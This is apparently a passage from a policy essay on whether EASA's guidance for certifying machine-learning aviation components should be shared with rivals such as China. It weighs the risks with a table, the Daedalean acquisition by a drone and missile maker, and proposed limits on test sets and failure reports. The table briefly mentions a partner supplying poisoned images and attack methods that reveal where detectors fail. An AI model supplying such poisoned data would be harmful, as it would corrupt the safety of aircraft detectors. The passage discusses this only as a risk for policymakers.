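Daedalean, which studied this function with EASA in the CoDANN project, now belongs to the defence company Destinus. Destinus makes military drones and a cruise missile, the Ruta, which is already operational with Ukraine, according to Warwick's *Uncrewed Startup Destinus To Buy AI Avionics Developer Daedalean*. Destinus says in AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* that it plans to use the technology to detect and classify objects in the air and on the ground. Daedalean will also continue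 its civil work.

Destinus paid 180 million Swiss francs (about $225 million) for Daedalean, according to ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean* (2026). The price covered software, products and more than 150 technical specialists, so it does not measure the value of know-how alone. Still, Destinus could have downloaded the CoDANN studies and the concept papers for free. The purchase suggests that most of the military value is in the people, code and data, and that a rival with only the documents gets a small part of it.

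### What rivals could safely share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons why a state might refuse to cooperate on AI safety. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm. The paper assesses four areas of work against these risks and argues that protocols and verification methods are easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations.

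EASA's guidance is closest to what the paper calls a protocol, a written version of procedures that engineers already know. A shared test set for aircraft detectors would be an evaluation. The table applies the paper's criteria to both.

| Risk | Published guidance | Shared test set and attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| Advances capability everywhere | Low; it mostly records existing practice | Moderate; developers will train towards a difficult test |
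| Helps a rival more | Moderate for a force with little experience of assurance | High; the rival learns where its detector fails |
| Exposes sensitive information | Low | High; the images show one's own aircraft and the tricks that hide them |
| Gives an opening for harm | Low, apart from attempts to influence the drafting | High; a partner could supply poisoned images |

The second row is less favourable to the guidance than Bucknall and colleagues' general judgement. They consider the risk minimal when all parties already know what a protocol records. But this guidance records the experience of European and American engineers, and the Chinese certification researchers who borrowed the W-shaped process evidently found something in it that they lacked.

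Bucknall and colleagues wrote about AI safety research in general and did not assess the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their criteria can be used to judge the risk of sharing something but not whether it is worth sharing. RAND reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning, recommending that the United States talk to China about risk management and incident reporting but avoid discussing technical methods. The aviation guidance contains both kinds of material, sometimes in the same objective.

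Discussing the guidance with a rival's engineers would probably reveal more than publishing it does, because they could ask what EASA meant and how others had complied. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* suggests that discussions of testing and evaluation could eventually extend to talks between armed forces. Such talks also build contacts that may be useful later. RAND attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to earlier contact between experts, and says that a lack of it hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan.

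Those contacts are now scarce. Strategic competition has derailed official engagement between the United States and China on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that helped run a meeting outside Beijing in July for experts from both countries. China still takes part in regular official meetings on civil aviation, which is a modest reason not to treat aviation safety guidance as a military secret.

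### What restriction would cost and what it could withhold

If European governments limited the guidance to trusted readers, manufacturers would suffer first. EASA is turning its concept papers into rules, and a company cannot comply with a rule it is not allowed to read. Foreign authorities also need to understand how EASA approved a learned component before they accept an aircraft that contains one. In September 2026, EASA told the Asia-Pacific authorities that AI systems, their supply chains and their data often cross borders, and invited them to continue technical exchanges.

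Restricting the guidance would hurt allied air forces too. The British notice on machine learning refers applicants to EASA's papers and the draft standard, which works because any British supplier can get them. Restriction would also reduce outside criticism. The Toulouse researchers were able to find ambiguous definitions in the learning assurance objectives because EASA had published the objectives.

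China might respond by writing separate standards and promoting them abroad. Bucknall and colleagues describe how world trade rules favour international standards over national ones, and how Chinese actors have pushed their preferred telecommunications standards through an international body and then enforced them on foreign companies in China. They consider such misuse exceptional. But two incompatible standards for machine learning components would make every export more expensive, and Western authorities would know less about how Chinese aircraft were approved.

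Restricting the guidance could keep rather little from a rival. EASA has already published Issue 2 and the draft of Issue 3, and hundreds of organisations have been able to get drafts of the industry standard. Researchers have also published much of the underlying method. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues set out a rigorous way to define an ODD in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). They worked for companies including Thales, Airbus and a NASA contractor, and NASA supported part of the work.

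RAND argues that even a few months' delay could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a reasonable argument for protecting a new training method, but a much weaker one for protecting guidance that has mostly been public for years.

Test sets, attack methods, developers' tools and the evidence from real certification projects are still worth protecting, and most of this material has never been public. Horowitz and Scharre suggest a similar division for military testing, in which a state describes its procedures but keeps technical details to itself. The United States already handles legal reviews of weapons this way, encouraging other countries to carry them out but not publishing its own.

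Failure reports are harder to classify because they can both reduce danger and help a rival. If a manufacturer announces that a certain haze blinds its detector, airlines can avoid the danger, but a rival learns both a weakness and how well the detector works otherwise. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a similar problem for laboratories that work on dual-use technology. In the model, voluntary public warnings encourage rivals to speed up but still lower the expected risk of accidents, provided that laboratories receive no reward for reporting. If they do, offering the same reward for confidential reports reduces the rivals' response. Aviation authorities could likewise accept confidential reports about learned components alongside public ones.

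The next important decision concerns EUROCAE's worked use cases, due in June 2027. They will help small allied authorities most, but they will also give a rival information it cannot get from the objectives alone. The committee could reduce this risk by choosing examples such as a taxiing warning or a fuel estimate, which would illustrate the method almost as well as an aircraft detector but be much less useful to someone building an interceptor.
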